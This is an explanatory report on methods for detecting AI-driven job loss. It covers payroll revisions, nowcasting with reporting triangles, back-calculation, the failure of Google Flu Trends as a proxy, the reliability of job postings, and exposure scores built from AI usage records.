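For July 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported a gain of 187,000 jobs. It revised this to 157,000 a month later and to 236,000 the month after that. Two annual benchmark revisions then lowered the estimate to 184,000 and, a year and a half after the first report, to 148,000.

Since 2003, monthly revisions have averaged 51,000 jobs, ignoring direction, according to the Congressional Research Service. Upward and downward revisions nearly cancel, leaving an average increase of 9,000. But *Measuring Payroll Employment* (Decker, 2026) finds that private-sector revisions more than doubled as a share of employment between 2015–2019 and 2020–2025, and that recent ones have been persistently downward. New seasonal factors accounted for most of the revision in 2021–2024, while over 90 percent of it in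 2025 came from the underlying data, which includes late replies.

The payroll estimate is partly a nowcast, an estimate of the present level made from incomplete reports. The bureau calculates how fast employment grew at employers that reported in both months and applies that rate to the rest of their industry. This works well if late reporters are growing at the same rate as early ones. New businesses cannot enter the sample until at least a year after their first hire, so the bureau uses a model to forecast how many jobs business openings and closings add. Decker calculates that in 2025 this forecast supplied more than 70 percent of the private job gains in the monthly releases. If AI enabled start-ups to manage with fewer employees, a forecast based mainly on past patterns could keep adding jobs that didn't exist.

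In its annual benchmark each February, the Bureau of Labor Statistics replaces its employment estimate for the previous March with a count that comes mostly from unemployment insurance tax records. The bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) lowered the estimate for March 2025 by 862,000 jobs, or 0.5 percent. That is about six times the number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. The bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026), published on August 28, lowers the estimate for March 2026 by only 79,000 jobs, with the final figure due in February 2027.

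A small national revision can hide larger ones in the industries that matter for detecting AI-driven job loss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025) lowered the estimate of total employment by 0.4 percent, but lowered the estimates for information by 2.1 percent and for professional and business services by 1.7 percent. These two industries had 16 percent of all jobs but accounted for 74 percent of the net revision. Anyone comparing them with the rest of the economy before the revision would have missed a relative decline of about 1.6 percent.

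The benchmark also gives little information about when the jobs disappeared. The bureau assumes the error built up steadily, so it spreads the correction evenly over the eleven months before March. If 100,000 jobs vanished suddenly in December and the monthly survey missed the loss, the revised series would show a gradual decline beginning the previous spring.

### The reporting triangle

Epidemiologists estimate missing reports by arranging the ones they have by the date of the event and the delay before the report. Suppose a state requires employers to report job losses, and every report arrives in the month of the loss or in one of the next two months. At the end of May, the state has these figures:

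| Month of job loss | Reported the same month | One month later | Two months later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 24,400 | 11,700 | 3,900 | 40,000 |
| February | 24,800 | 13,000 | 4,200 | 42,000 |
| March | 27,000 | 13,400 | 4,600 | 45,000 |
| April | 28,900 | 14,300 | | 43,200 |
| May | 30,000 | | | 30,000 |

The reporting triangle is named for the empty cells at its lower right. Job losses seem to have fallen by a third since March only because most of the later reports have not yet arrived.

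The first step in correcting this is to find out how quickly reports usually arrive. For January to March, the months with complete data, the state received 76,200 of 127,000 reports in the month of the loss, or 60 percent. By the end of the next month it had 114,300, or 90 percent. Then

estimated total = reports so far / share usually reported by now.

For April this gives 43,200 / 0.9 = 48,000, and for May 30,000 / 0.6 = 50,000. Job losses have been rising, even though the reported counts fell. Insurers use much the same calculation to estimate how many claims they still have to pay for accidents that have already happened.

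The estimate for May is less reliable than the one for April. One reason is chance. If each report independently has a probability p of having arrived, and N is the true total, the relative standard error is

√[(1 − p) / (p × N)].

If there are 50,000 job losses and 60 percent of the reports have arrived, the standard error of the estimated total is about 0.4 percent of that total. For an occupation in one county with 50 losses, it is about 12 percent, rising to 42 percent if only 10 percent of the reports have arrived. Anyone monitoring small groups for an early effect will often have to work with estimates this uncertain.

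With larger numbers, the main risk is using the wrong share. The next table shows how much an error of 5 percentage points in the share changes an estimate of 50,000.

| Assumed share reported | Reports so far | True total if the share is 5 points higher | True total if the share is 5 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45,000 | 47,400 | 52,900 |
| 60% | 30,000 | 46,200 | 54,500 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 40,000 | 66,700 |
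| 10% | 5,000 | 33,300 | 100,000 |

Waiting a month for more reports can therefore improve an estimate more than any refinement of the method.

The share of job losses that employers report in the same month can also change without anyone noticing. Suppose it rises from 60 to 75 percent after the state introduces an online form. With 48,000 true job losses, 36,000 reports arrive. Dividing by the old 60 percent gives an estimate of 60,000, a false rise of 25 percent. A staff shortage that slowed processing would create a false fall.

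Shifts of this size do occur. The payroll survey's collection rate at first release reached 86.1 percent in October 2014, according to CEIC's *United States Current Employment Statistics*. It then fell to an average of 60.4 percent in 2024 and was 66.8 percent in December 2025. If the survey had been a simple count, an analyst still using the 2014 rate in 2024 would have underestimated the total by 30 percent.

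One remedy is to estimate the shares from recent months only. The estimates then adapt to change faster but are based on fewer reports. The analyst must also leave out months that are still incomplete, or allow for their missing reports. Otherwise the data will omit the long delays, and reporting will look faster than it is.

### Bayesian nowcasts

A Bayesian nowcast starts from the same triangle but estimates the totals and the delay pattern together, with a range of uncertainty for each. McGough and colleagues published one widely used version in 2020, under the name Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing, and tested it on dengue in Puerto Rico and influenza-like illness in the United States. In simplified form, the model is

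expected reports for week t with delay d = N(t) × β(d)

log N(t) = log N(t − 1) + random change.

N(t) is the true number of cases in week t, and β(d) is the share of reports that arrive with a delay of d weeks. The shares add up to 1. The actual number of reports varies around the expected number.

The second equation pulls the estimates for neighboring weeks closer together. If only a tenth of the reports for the latest week have arrived, dividing their number by 0.1 gives a very uncertain estimate of the total. The Bayesian model relies more on earlier weeks at first, and gives the new reports more weight as they accumulate. In the tests by McGough and colleagues, this link between weeks helped most when the delay pattern was changing.

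The link makes sudden changes harder to detect. If job losses doubled in one week, the first nowcast would probably understate the rise, because the model treats such jumps as unlikely. Analysts must either choose how much random change the model allows or let the model learn it from past data in which AI had no effect. Some nowcasts also use a faster signal, as Google Flu Trends did with web searches.

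New York City's health department used the method for COVID-19, and Greene and colleagues evaluated its estimates of confirmed cases from March to May 2020 in a 2021 paper. Half of the reports arrived within two days of diagnosis. Nowcasts were most accurate when they were made on Mondays and judged only on their weekday estimates, with an average error of 183 cases a day when the average was 2,914, or about 6 percent. Estimating delays from the latest two weeks worked better than using three. Weekend estimates were less accurate because fewer people got tested and the model did not account for the day of the week.

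Results were weaker in Germany, where Wolffram and colleagues had research teams apply eight methods to COVID-19 hospital admissions in real time each day from November 2021 to April 2022. Some of those reports took weeks or months to arrive. The methods removed much of the error, but most teams allowed too little for very long delays, so their estimates were slightly low. Nearly all the uncertainty ranges were too narrow. Labor records with delays of several months are more like the German data than New York's.

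### Working backward from AIDS to infection

A nowcast estimates how many events have happened but have not yet been reported. In the 1980s, epidemiologists wanted to look further back than unreported AIDS diagnoses and estimate how many people had already caught HIV. Most infected people had no symptoms and had never been tested, but doctors were reporting AIDS diagnoses. Without treatment, about half of infected people developed AIDS within ten years.

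Ron Brookmeyer and Mitchell Gail used these two facts in a 1986 paper in *The Lancet*. Their method, back-calculation, looks for the past infections that would best explain the diagnoses seen so far:

diagnoses in year t = sum over earlier years s of [infections in year s × f(t − s)].

The function f is the incubation distribution, which gives the share of infected people who develop AIDS one year after infection, two years after, and so on. Researchers estimated it from people with a known date of infection, such as patients who had received contaminated blood. They could then use the number of infections to predict how many more people would develop AIDS even if nobody else caught the virus.

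Back-calculation provides very little information about recent infections, because hardly anyone infected in the past year has developed AIDS yet. It also fails if the distribution of times from infection to diagnosis changes. From 1987 the drug zidovudine delayed AIDS in some patients, so a slower rise in diagnoses no longer necessarily meant fewer past infections. In 1993 the United States broadened its case definition, which more than doubled reported cases that year without a matching increase in disease.

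For AI-driven job loss, an employer's decision to do without a job could correspond to an infection, and the recorded loss to a diagnosis. Suppose a monitor records 200, 900 and 1,900 job losses due to AI in the first three quarters of a year, and employers made no such decisions before that year. Suppose also that 20 percent of losses are recorded in the quarter of the decision, 50 percent in the next quarter and 30 percent in the quarter after that.

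The 200 losses in the first quarter are 20 percent of that quarter's decisions, so employers made 1,000 decisions. Half of those, 500, produce losses in the second quarter. The other 400 of the second quarter's 900 losses come from new decisions, of which there were 400 / 0.2 = 2,000. In the third quarter, 1,000 losses come from the second quarter's decisions and 300 from the first quarter's. The remaining 600 come from 3,000 new decisions. Employers have therefore decided to eliminate 6,000 jobs, of which 3,000 have yet to appear in the records as losses.

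If only half of the losses appear within three quarters, in shares of 10, 25 and 15 percent, and the rest appear later, every estimate doubles.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Total | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded losses | 200 | 900 | 1,900 | 3,000 | |
| Decisions, faster delay | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Decisions, slower delay | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 9,000 |

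Both versions fit the recorded losses perfectly, so the records cannot show which delay is right. But one version implies that 3,000 more people will lose their jobs, and the other implies 9,000.

Small errors in the early data also distort the estimates greatly. If the first quarter's count had been 300 losses instead of 200, the faster delay would give 1,500, then 750, then 5,375 decisions, which is a fall followed by a large jump instead of steady growth. Epidemiologists avoid such swings by assuming that infections follow a smooth curve, but the result then depends on which curve they choose.

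The example also assumes that AI caused all the recorded losses. In practice the input would be excess displacement, which includes losses from other causes, so in a recession back-calculation could produce an estimate of thousands of AI decisions that no firm made. Studies that follow employment at firms after they adopt AI could help estimate the delay, but firms choose when to adopt, and the delay may shrink as the technology improves. If firms took a year to act on the chatbots of 2023 but only three months to act on the AI agents of 2026, recorded losses would jump for a while even if the number of decisions stayed the same.

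### Which labor series suit these methods

Weekly claims are the best candidate for a reporting triangle because the files are large, new data arrive every week, and states can sort claims by both the date the job ended and the date of filing. The published totals need little correction because they count claims by the week of filing. The delay between losing a job and filing is harder to correct for, and it can lengthen when severance pay or an overloaded website leads people to file later. Late claims also affect California's tracker.

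Reporting and revisions in the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages also follow a regular pattern. About 91 percent of the data comes from employers' reports, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the rest. The bureau's figures show that this share has hardly changed since late 2023. On a fixed schedule, the bureau revises first-quarter data four times and fourth-quarter data once. The census is slow but still useful for correcting the payroll survey before the benchmark. Its figures for the first quarter of 2026 came out on August 28, more than five months before the final benchmark is due. Decker says that outside analysts' forecasts of the benchmark from these data seem to have performed well in recent years.

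The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes files that show each month's payroll survey figure as it stood in every later release. But the revisions do not follow a stable enough pattern for a simple correction. They showed no consistent direction from 2015 to 2019, then were mostly downward for several years. It is safer to use the files to set a realistic margin of error for the first estimate, or to wait a month for the second, when about 89 percent of expected reports are in.

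A triangle by industry is only now becoming possible for job openings and turnover. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' database has response rates at the first and second releases back to 2015 for the total, but only back to January 2026 for individual industries (*JOLTS response rates have been added to the online public database*, 2026). The corrections can be large compared with the monthly changes. In the July 2026 release, the bureau lowered June's job openings by 177,000, about twice the increase of 89,000 it reported for July.

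Nowcasting late reports cannot improve the household survey, because no more replies arrive once interviewing stops after about ten days. The occupational statistics are published too infrequently and pool too many years of data for nowcasting to help. It might work for individual states in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, but each state would need its own delay pattern.

None of these series can yet support back-calculation from job losses to employers' decisions about AI, because the method requires knowing the delay between the decision and the loss. Mass-layoff notices cover a small part of that delay, since they give the dates of both the notice and the planned layoff.

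## Indirect signals that stop tracking the outcome

Nowcasting still requires some reports of actual job losses. When these take too long to arrive, a monitor can use a proxy signal, which is easy to observe and stands in for an outcome that is slow or hard to observe. Epidemiologists have tried sales of cold medicine and calls to medical advice lines. For job losses, the usual candidates are online job postings, web searches, news reports of layoffs and professional profiles on sites such as LinkedIn.

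A proxy works only while its link to the outcome is stable, and the only way to know whether it is stable is to keep checking the proxy against slower, better data. For job postings the link is simple arithmetic:

hires = job postings / postings per hire.

Anyone who uses job postings to measure hiring assumes that the number of postings per hire doesn't change. If that number rises from 2 to 2.5 while total postings stay flat, hiring has fallen by 20 percent.

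### How Google chose its search terms

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, is the best-known failure of a proxy. It estimated the share of visits to American doctors that were for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects this figure from clinics but publishes it one to two weeks late, whereas Google's estimate was ready in about a day.

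Google's engineers began with the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches, so that growth in Google's traffic would not matter. They tested every query on its own against the official figures for nine regions and ranked the queries by correlation. Then they added together the top 45, the number that gave the best fit on held-back data. The model was

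log-odds of I(t) = α × log-odds of Q(t) + error,

where I(t) is the share of visits for influenza-like illness in week t, Q(t) is the share of searches that used one of the 45 queries, and the log-odds of a share p is ln[p/(1 − p)]. On 42 later weeks that the engineers had not used, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

Those weeks covered only one more ordinary winter. In spring 2009 a new strain of influenza, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that during the first wave, Google's estimates rose above their normal seasonal level by only 3 percent as much as the official ones did. In New York City, influenza-like illness reached 14.3 percent of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for the state peaked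 at 1.4 percent.

*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that the correlation between Google's flu model and the official figures fell from 0.91 before the 2009 pandemic to 0.29 during its first wave. Almost half of the search volume in the model concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia. These searches had tracked influenza well in earlier winters, but in 2009 people made fewer of them than the number of patients would have predicted. In September 2009 Google introduced a new model with about 160 queries, mostly for flu symptoms. Its correlation for the first wave was 0.95, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because Google had used data from that wave to build it.

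### Estimates at twice the true level

The new model erred in the opposite direction, overestimating influenza-like illness by more than 50 percent in the 2011–12 season. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the worst week, in January 2013, it put influenza-like illness at 10.56 percent of visits when the official figure was 4.52 percent, according to *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own review by Copeland, Romano and colleagues.

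The review attributed the error to news coverage, which had led worried people to search for flu whether or not they were ill. Google had a filter for such surges, but it was designed for spikes of three to seven days, and the extra searches that winter lasted all season.

David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy, Gary King and Alessandro Vespignani argued in a 2014 article that a media panic in one winter could not explain two years of overestimates by Google Flu Trends. They proposed two other causes, overfitting and changes to Google's search engine. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) calls their article the most comprehensive and commonly cited study of these errors.

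Overfitting means a model has learned accidental features of its data. Google had tested 50 million queries against 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions). If those points had been independent, the best of 50 million unrelated queries would have reached a correlation of only about 0.16 by chance. But influenza rises every winter in every region, so the points largely repeat each other. If they held only as much information as 20 independent points, the best unrelated query would have reached about 0.9. Searches for high school basketball scored in the top 100 because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. Lazer and colleagues called the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector", which would explain why it missed an outbreak in spring.

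Google was also changing its search engine, and reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. From 2011 it suggested related searches, and from early 2012 it answered searches for symptoms such as "fever" with possible diagnoses. Both features could have led people with ordinary colds to search for flu. Searches about flu treatments, and about how to tell a cold from flu, correlated closely with the model's errors. This evidence is only suggestive, because Google never published its list of queries and outsiders could not rerun the model.

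### Models that corrected themselves

Much of the error was avoidable. According to Google Research's *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, the original model used official data only for training, not during the season. Google also kept the 2009 version for several years because it seemed to work. When Copeland and colleagues refitted it with data through 2012, its estimate for the worst week dropped from 10.56 to 8.21 percent. A different statistical method, which gave each query its own weight, lowered the estimate to 5.82 percent.

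Outside researchers went further, with Santillana et al. (2014) reselecting the queries and updating the model every week as new official figures came out. Yang, Santillana and Kou, in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, also added past official figures to the model and refitted it every week on the previous two years of data. The next table gives each method's typical error (root mean squared error) as a multiple of the error from repeating last week's official figure.

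| Method | 2009–2015 | 2011–12 season | 2012–13 season | 2014–15 season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 3.02 | 4.45 | 0.70 |
| Past official figures only | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| Searches, refitted weekly (Santillana et al.) | 0.92 | 2.03 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Searches and past official figures, refitted weekly (ARGO) | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

Over the whole period, Google Flu Trends did worse than using no model. Refitting it weekly removed most of the error in 2012–13, but only ARGO, which combined search data with official figures, beat the simple alternative in every season. Even ARGO missed the 2012–13 peak by a week, while Google Flu Trends missed it by about four weeks.

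Kandula and Shaman add that the CDC's first figures are incomplete, so Google's estimates should be compared with what officials knew at the time. They corrected those estimates using the previous three weeks of Google and CDC data. This cut the mean squared error by 44 percent, making it lower than that of the CDC's first figures, which came out a week later. In 2012–13 the error fell from 5.75 to 0.62, although the CDC's first figures were still more accurate that season, with an error of 0.43. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* also reports that adding search data to past flu levels reduced errors by 16 to 53 percent, provided the model kept updating.

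So the searches did contain useful information, and the design was mainly at fault. Labor analysts cannot copy the solution directly, though, because it depended on fast official data. Researchers could correct flu models every week because the true figure arrived within a fortnight. Detailed employment data take months to arrive, and no official series measures AI displacement at all. Analysts can check a labor proxy against hiring or employment, but not against the job losses that AI caused.

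### Four ways for the link to break

Chance correlation is a greater danger for labor proxies than it was for flu proxies, because Google had several winters of data, while the United States has had only one long hiring slowdown since ChatGPT's release. Many of the thousands of job titles, skills and search terms will have declined since 2022 for unrelated reasons, and all of those will correlate with the slowdown. Analysts also tend to study whatever the available data cover, which Brookings calls "streetlamp bias".

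Changes to a platform can shift a proxy suddenly. A job board might remove duplicate listings, or a networking site might start reminding members to update their profiles. AI companies' usage records have the same weakness. Google Trends, the public source for search data, is unstable even without a redesign. Yang and colleagues downloaded figures for the same queries on 25 days in one month and found that the figures varied. AI may also weaken search data, because people who ask a chatbot how to claim unemployment benefits instead of searching Google don't appear in Google's figures. If workers in exposed occupations switch to chatbots first, search data will miss the people who most need to be monitored.

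Professional profiles cover office workers well, but they depend on people updating them. Someone who loses a job may leave it listed until they find another, so losses appear late. Changes in job titles can also look like job losses. If a tenth of software developers start calling themselves AI engineers, a tracker that follows the old title will show a 10 percent decline even if nobody has lost a job.

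Searches for unemployment benefits and claims soared together in March 2020, so the link can be strong when layoffs are massive. But news coverage also changes what people search for, as it did with flu. In quieter times, one well-publicized round of layoffs could lead thousands of anxious people to look up benefits while they still have jobs. Searches also give little earlier warning than the weekly claims figures. Graduates who have never worked usually cannot claim benefits, so they have little reason to search for them.

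Trackers that count news stories about layoffs measure journalists' interest as well as layoffs. If the press goes from reporting 10 percent of AI-related cuts to reporting 30 percent, the count triples even if the number of cuts stays the same. Brookings warns of a "narrator's bias", since journalists and researchers can easily see how AI threatens their own jobs. Employers also have an incentive to credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which can distort these counts.

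People begin to game a measure once it has consequences. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. Lazer and colleagues saw no sign that anybody had manipulated Google Flu Trends, but little depended on its estimates. If a fall in job postings obliged a company to file reports or pay for retraining, the company could keep advertising jobs it didn't plan to fill. Google kept the queries it tracked secret, partly to prevent distortion. After a newspaper published one of them in 2008, searches for it rose immediately. But secrecy also stopped outsiders from finding the model's faults, and a public agency would find it hard to justify.

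### Job postings before and after ChatGPT

Job postings are the most widely used labor proxy because they appear quickly and describe the occupation in detail. In principle, they can also reveal a hiring freeze before employment falls. Iscenko and Curto Millet studied more than 238 million US postings from September 2019 to August 2025, which the data company Lightcast collected from over 220,000 online sources. They found that postings in occupations exposed to AI peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Postings in these occupations also dropped more than those in other occupations in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

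Postings for junior and senior roles in AI-exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, and the junior postings stabilized sooner. If AI were replacing beginners, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones. The pattern fits a general pullback in hiring, whether or not interest rates caused it. Brookings notes that Morgan Frank and colleagues reached similar results.

The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) repeats the comparison using Anthropic's observed exposure scores. Postings in more exposed occupations began to fall behind those in less exposed ones before 2022, with no clear further break after ChatGPT's release. The gap stopped growing after 2023, although AI use kept spreading.

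*Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, by Dodini and Smith at the Dallas Fed, reaches the opposite conclusion using the same source of postings and an Anthropic measure of AI exposure. It compares occupations within the same industry in Texas. For every additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that AI could automate, postings fell by 5 percent by the end of 2023 and by about 8 percent by early 2025. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced total online postings in Texas by 2.6 percent in 2025, and they found similar results for the whole country.

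Comparing occupations within industries helps because it removes the effect of industry-wide changes, such as a slump across technology firms. But attributing the decline to AI also requires assuming that demand for exposed and unexposed occupations would otherwise have followed the same trend, and the New York Fed's results give reason to doubt that. Postings can therefore show that demand for exposed occupations weakened, but they are poor evidence that AI was the cause.

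Job postings may not measure hiring reliably. Some are "ghost jobs", which employers advertise without intending to fill them. In letters to federal agencies, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) cites a survey in which 40 percent of employers admitted to this. Their motives include collecting résumés for later, meeting compliance rules and appearing to grow. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (2024) gives an estimate by Lisa Simon, chief economist of the analytics firm Revelio Labs, that one in five postings led to no hire in 2018 and one in two in 2024. On those figures, 100 postings produced 80 hires in 2018 but only 50 in 2024, so hiring could have fallen by almost 40 percent while the number of postings stayed the same.

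The problem seems to be larger in some of the industries most exposed to AI. In an analysis reported by the trade publication HR Dive, the gap between openings and hires was 48 percent in information and 44 percent in financial activities, while in construction hires roughly matched openings. Some of the unfilled openings are genuine, but the employers cannot find suitable people or lose the budget after advertising.

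AI is also changing how people apply for jobs. If 1,000 job seekers use AI to send 50 applications each instead of 10, employers receive 50,000 applications instead of 10,000, although no more people are looking for work. Applications per posting are then no longer a useful sign of how scarce jobs are. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports that postings per hire rose by 264 percent in the year to July 2026. If postings had stayed level, that would imply a 73 percent fall in hiring. Official figures show no fall close to that size, so most of the increase must come from a change in how postings relate to hires.

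The official count of job openings is less vulnerable to ghost jobs than counts of advertisements, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers directly. An opening counts only if a specific position exists, work could start within 30 days and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. Gallego suspects that some ghost jobs are still counted, and points out that openings have exceeded hires by 2.2 million a month since 2024. That gap is weak evidence by itself, because openings are counted at one point in time and hires over a whole month. With 7.7 million openings and 5.4 million hires a month, the gap would arise even if every job were real and took about six weeks to fill.

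The bureau checked 91,809 employer reports from June 2021 to May 2022 for companies that had reported the same openings at several sites, and flagged only 69, or 0.08 percent, as likely overcounts. It did not look for openings that nobody meant to fill, so this check does not show how common those are either.

### What a proxy must pass

A proxy that passed every check below could reasonably trigger an investigation. Job postings do not pass yet.

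| Check | Job postings in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A slower, better source measures the outcome that the proxy stands in for | Passes for hiring, fails for AI displacement |
| On new data, the proxy beats repeating the latest official figure | Unproven: the three postings studies above do not test it |
| The proxy stayed quiet in earlier shocks that had nothing to do with AI | Fails: postings in exposed occupations also fell more in early 2020 |
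| The operator compares the proxy with each new official figure, refits it, and suspends it if the link moves beyond a preset limit | Possible monthly for broad industries, much slower for occupations |
| The data provider announces changes and runs old and new versions side by side | Needs an agreement with the provider |
| The operator tracks news coverage separately, to see whether it explains a change | Feasible, and more important for searches and layoff news |
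| Faking the signal costs more than anyone could gain from it | Fails if money or legal duties depend on it, because postings are cheap |
| A source with different weaknesses shows the same change | Payroll records could provide this |

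## AI usage records and exposure scores

AI companies' usage records show which kinds of work people already do with AI. This use comes earlier on the path to job loss than changes in job postings do, so tracking it, like tracking exposure in environmental health, could give warning before any employer cuts a job. It could also give many false alarms, because employers can respond to AI in many ways other than employing fewer people.

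### From conversations to a score

The company takes a sample of conversations and removes identifying details. A language model then classifies each conversation using a fixed set of questions. Anthropic (2026), for example, uses its model Claude to classify conversations by purpose (work, study or personal), task complexity, and Claude's degree of autonomy. The model also matches each conversation to a task in O\*NET, a Labor Department database that lists the tasks of every occupation. This links the conversation to an occupation, although the company usually doesn't know the user's job. The model also separates delegation, in which the user hands over a task with little further input, from collaboration, in which the user works through it with the model. Anthropic calls these automation and augmentation.

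Two of the company's economists, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), turn such records into the score they call observed exposure. They count a task as covered if it passes the time-saving test from *GPTs are GPTs*, with or without extra software, and if enough work-related conversations match it. Delegated use then counts in full and collaborative use counts half. In simplified form,

task coverage = delegated share + 0.5 × (1 − delegated share).

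An occupation's score is the average coverage of its tasks, weighted by the time people spend on each. The following example calculates the score for insurance claims clerks, using invented figures.

| Task | Share of working time | Feasible for a language model | Enough use in the records | Delegated share | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter claims from forms | 30% | Yes | Yes | 80% | 0.9 |
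| Write to policyholders | 20% | Yes | Yes | 40% | 0.7 |
| Check claims against policies | 25% | Yes | No | | 0 |
| Answer phone calls | 15% | With extra software | No | | 0 |
| Sort paper mail | 10% | No | No | | 0 |

Observed exposure is 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.7, or 0.41. The theoretical score, in which tasks that need extra software count half, is 0.83.

The score depends heavily on the threshold for minimum use. If a few more conversations about checking claims push that task over the threshold, and users delegate the task in half of them, the score rises from 0.41 to 0.60. Above the threshold, the score is the same whether one clerk in twenty uses AI for the task or all of them do.

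### What the AI companies publish

Anthropic has published its usage data since 2025 as the Anthropic Economic Index. For the latest edition, from June 2026, the company replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling. Anthropic (2026) found that on April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample from mid-April would have greatly overstated the exposure of tax preparers. The sample for the previous edition ran from February 5 to 12, and Anthropic acknowledged in its March report that it was also releasing a new model at the time.

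New products can change the figures too. A blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat or Cowork apps, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programming. If writers moved to Claude Code, the share of delegated work would rise, and so would any score that gives delegation extra weight, even if employers still needed just as many writers.

Anthropic also surveyed some of its users and linked the answers of about 9,700 to their usage. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but only 4 percent of sessions matched management tasks. Managers evidently use Claude for tasks, such as writing or analysis, that the classifier assigns to other occupations. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4 percent of US employment.

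OpenAI published a comparable study of ChatGPT in September 2025, co-authored by the Harvard economist David Deming. It covered consumer accounts, and nearly three-quarters of the messages were unrelated to paid work. Deming told Harvard (2025) that educators used ChatGPT most for documenting and recording information, not for teaching, while salespeople used it most for making decisions and solving problems. He became more skeptical that AI is replacing entry-level workers because people in very different jobs use ChatGPT in such similar ways. However, a tool that helps with every office job could reduce the need for junior workers in all of them.

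*Working with AI* (2025), by Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, classifies conversations with the company's Copilot assistant by what the user was trying to do and by what the AI did. When someone asks how to print a document, for example, the user is trying to operate office equipment, while the AI is training someone to use it. This distinction helps separate occupations whose work AI might perform from those it might assist. Google has studied 15 million interactions with its Gemini models. LeadDev's *What 15 million Gemini conversations tell us about AI at work* (2026) reports that even in occupations that had adopted Gemini, people typically used it for only 21 percent of the tasks.

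### Observed exposure and unemployment

In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory reported a wide gap between what AI could do and what people used Claude for. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the work, but observed exposure was 33 percent. Authorizing drug refills, a task that earlier researchers had rated fully feasible, did not appear in the records. Computer programmers had the highest exposure score, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers scored 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, scored zero.

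The two economists then used the Current Population Survey to compare how unemployment had changed since ChatGPT's release in the most exposed quarter of workers and in the group that scored zero. The exposed group's unemployment had risen slightly relative to the unexposed group's, but the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

They estimate that the comparison could detect a relative increase of about 1 percentage point, or roughly 400,000 more unemployed people in the exposed group. A "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled the group's unemployment rate from 3 to 6 percent should therefore be visible. If the most exposed tenth of all workers lost their jobs, the group's rate would rise to 43 percent. But if AI raised unemployment equally in both groups, the comparison would not detect the increase.

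The two groups also differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. Workers in the exposed group earned 47 percent more on average and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more in the unexposed group because more of its members worked in person. Any future shock that affects office and restaurant workers differently could hide an effect of AI or be mistaken for one.

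The study also tracked how many workers aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. The share entering unexposed occupations stayed at about 2 percent a month, while the share entering the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. On average since ChatGPT's release, entry into exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference. Older workers showed no such decline. Some young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school. According to TechInformed, the chart's first version had the two groups' labels reversed, and Anthropic corrected it within days.

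Massenkoff and McCrory say they published the method "before meaningful effects have emerged" so that later findings would be more reliable than explanations devised afterward. They cite an earlier attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad. It classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs was still growing. Medical researchers similarly register the main outcome of a drug trial in advance so that they can't choose whichever outcome looks best.

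That protection is incomplete here because Anthropic plans to update the scores with new usage data. Workers could then move in or out of the exposed group between editions, and the unemployment gap could change for that reason alone. Anyone using the method for monitoring should also keep calculating the gap with the original scores.

### Checking the logs against a survey of workers

Researchers who ask workers what they use AI for don't have to guess the workers' occupations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of about 5,000 American adults per wave. Respondents gave their occupation and saw its ten most important O\*NET tasks. They marked the tasks they did, then the ones they regularly used AI for. Four waves from August 2025 to May 2026 covered nearly 14,000 workers.

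The survey results differ greatly from the chat logs. The researchers compared AI use by task in their survey and in the Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot logs, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. The ten most common tasks made up 46 to 61 percent of use in the chat logs but only 22 percent in the survey.

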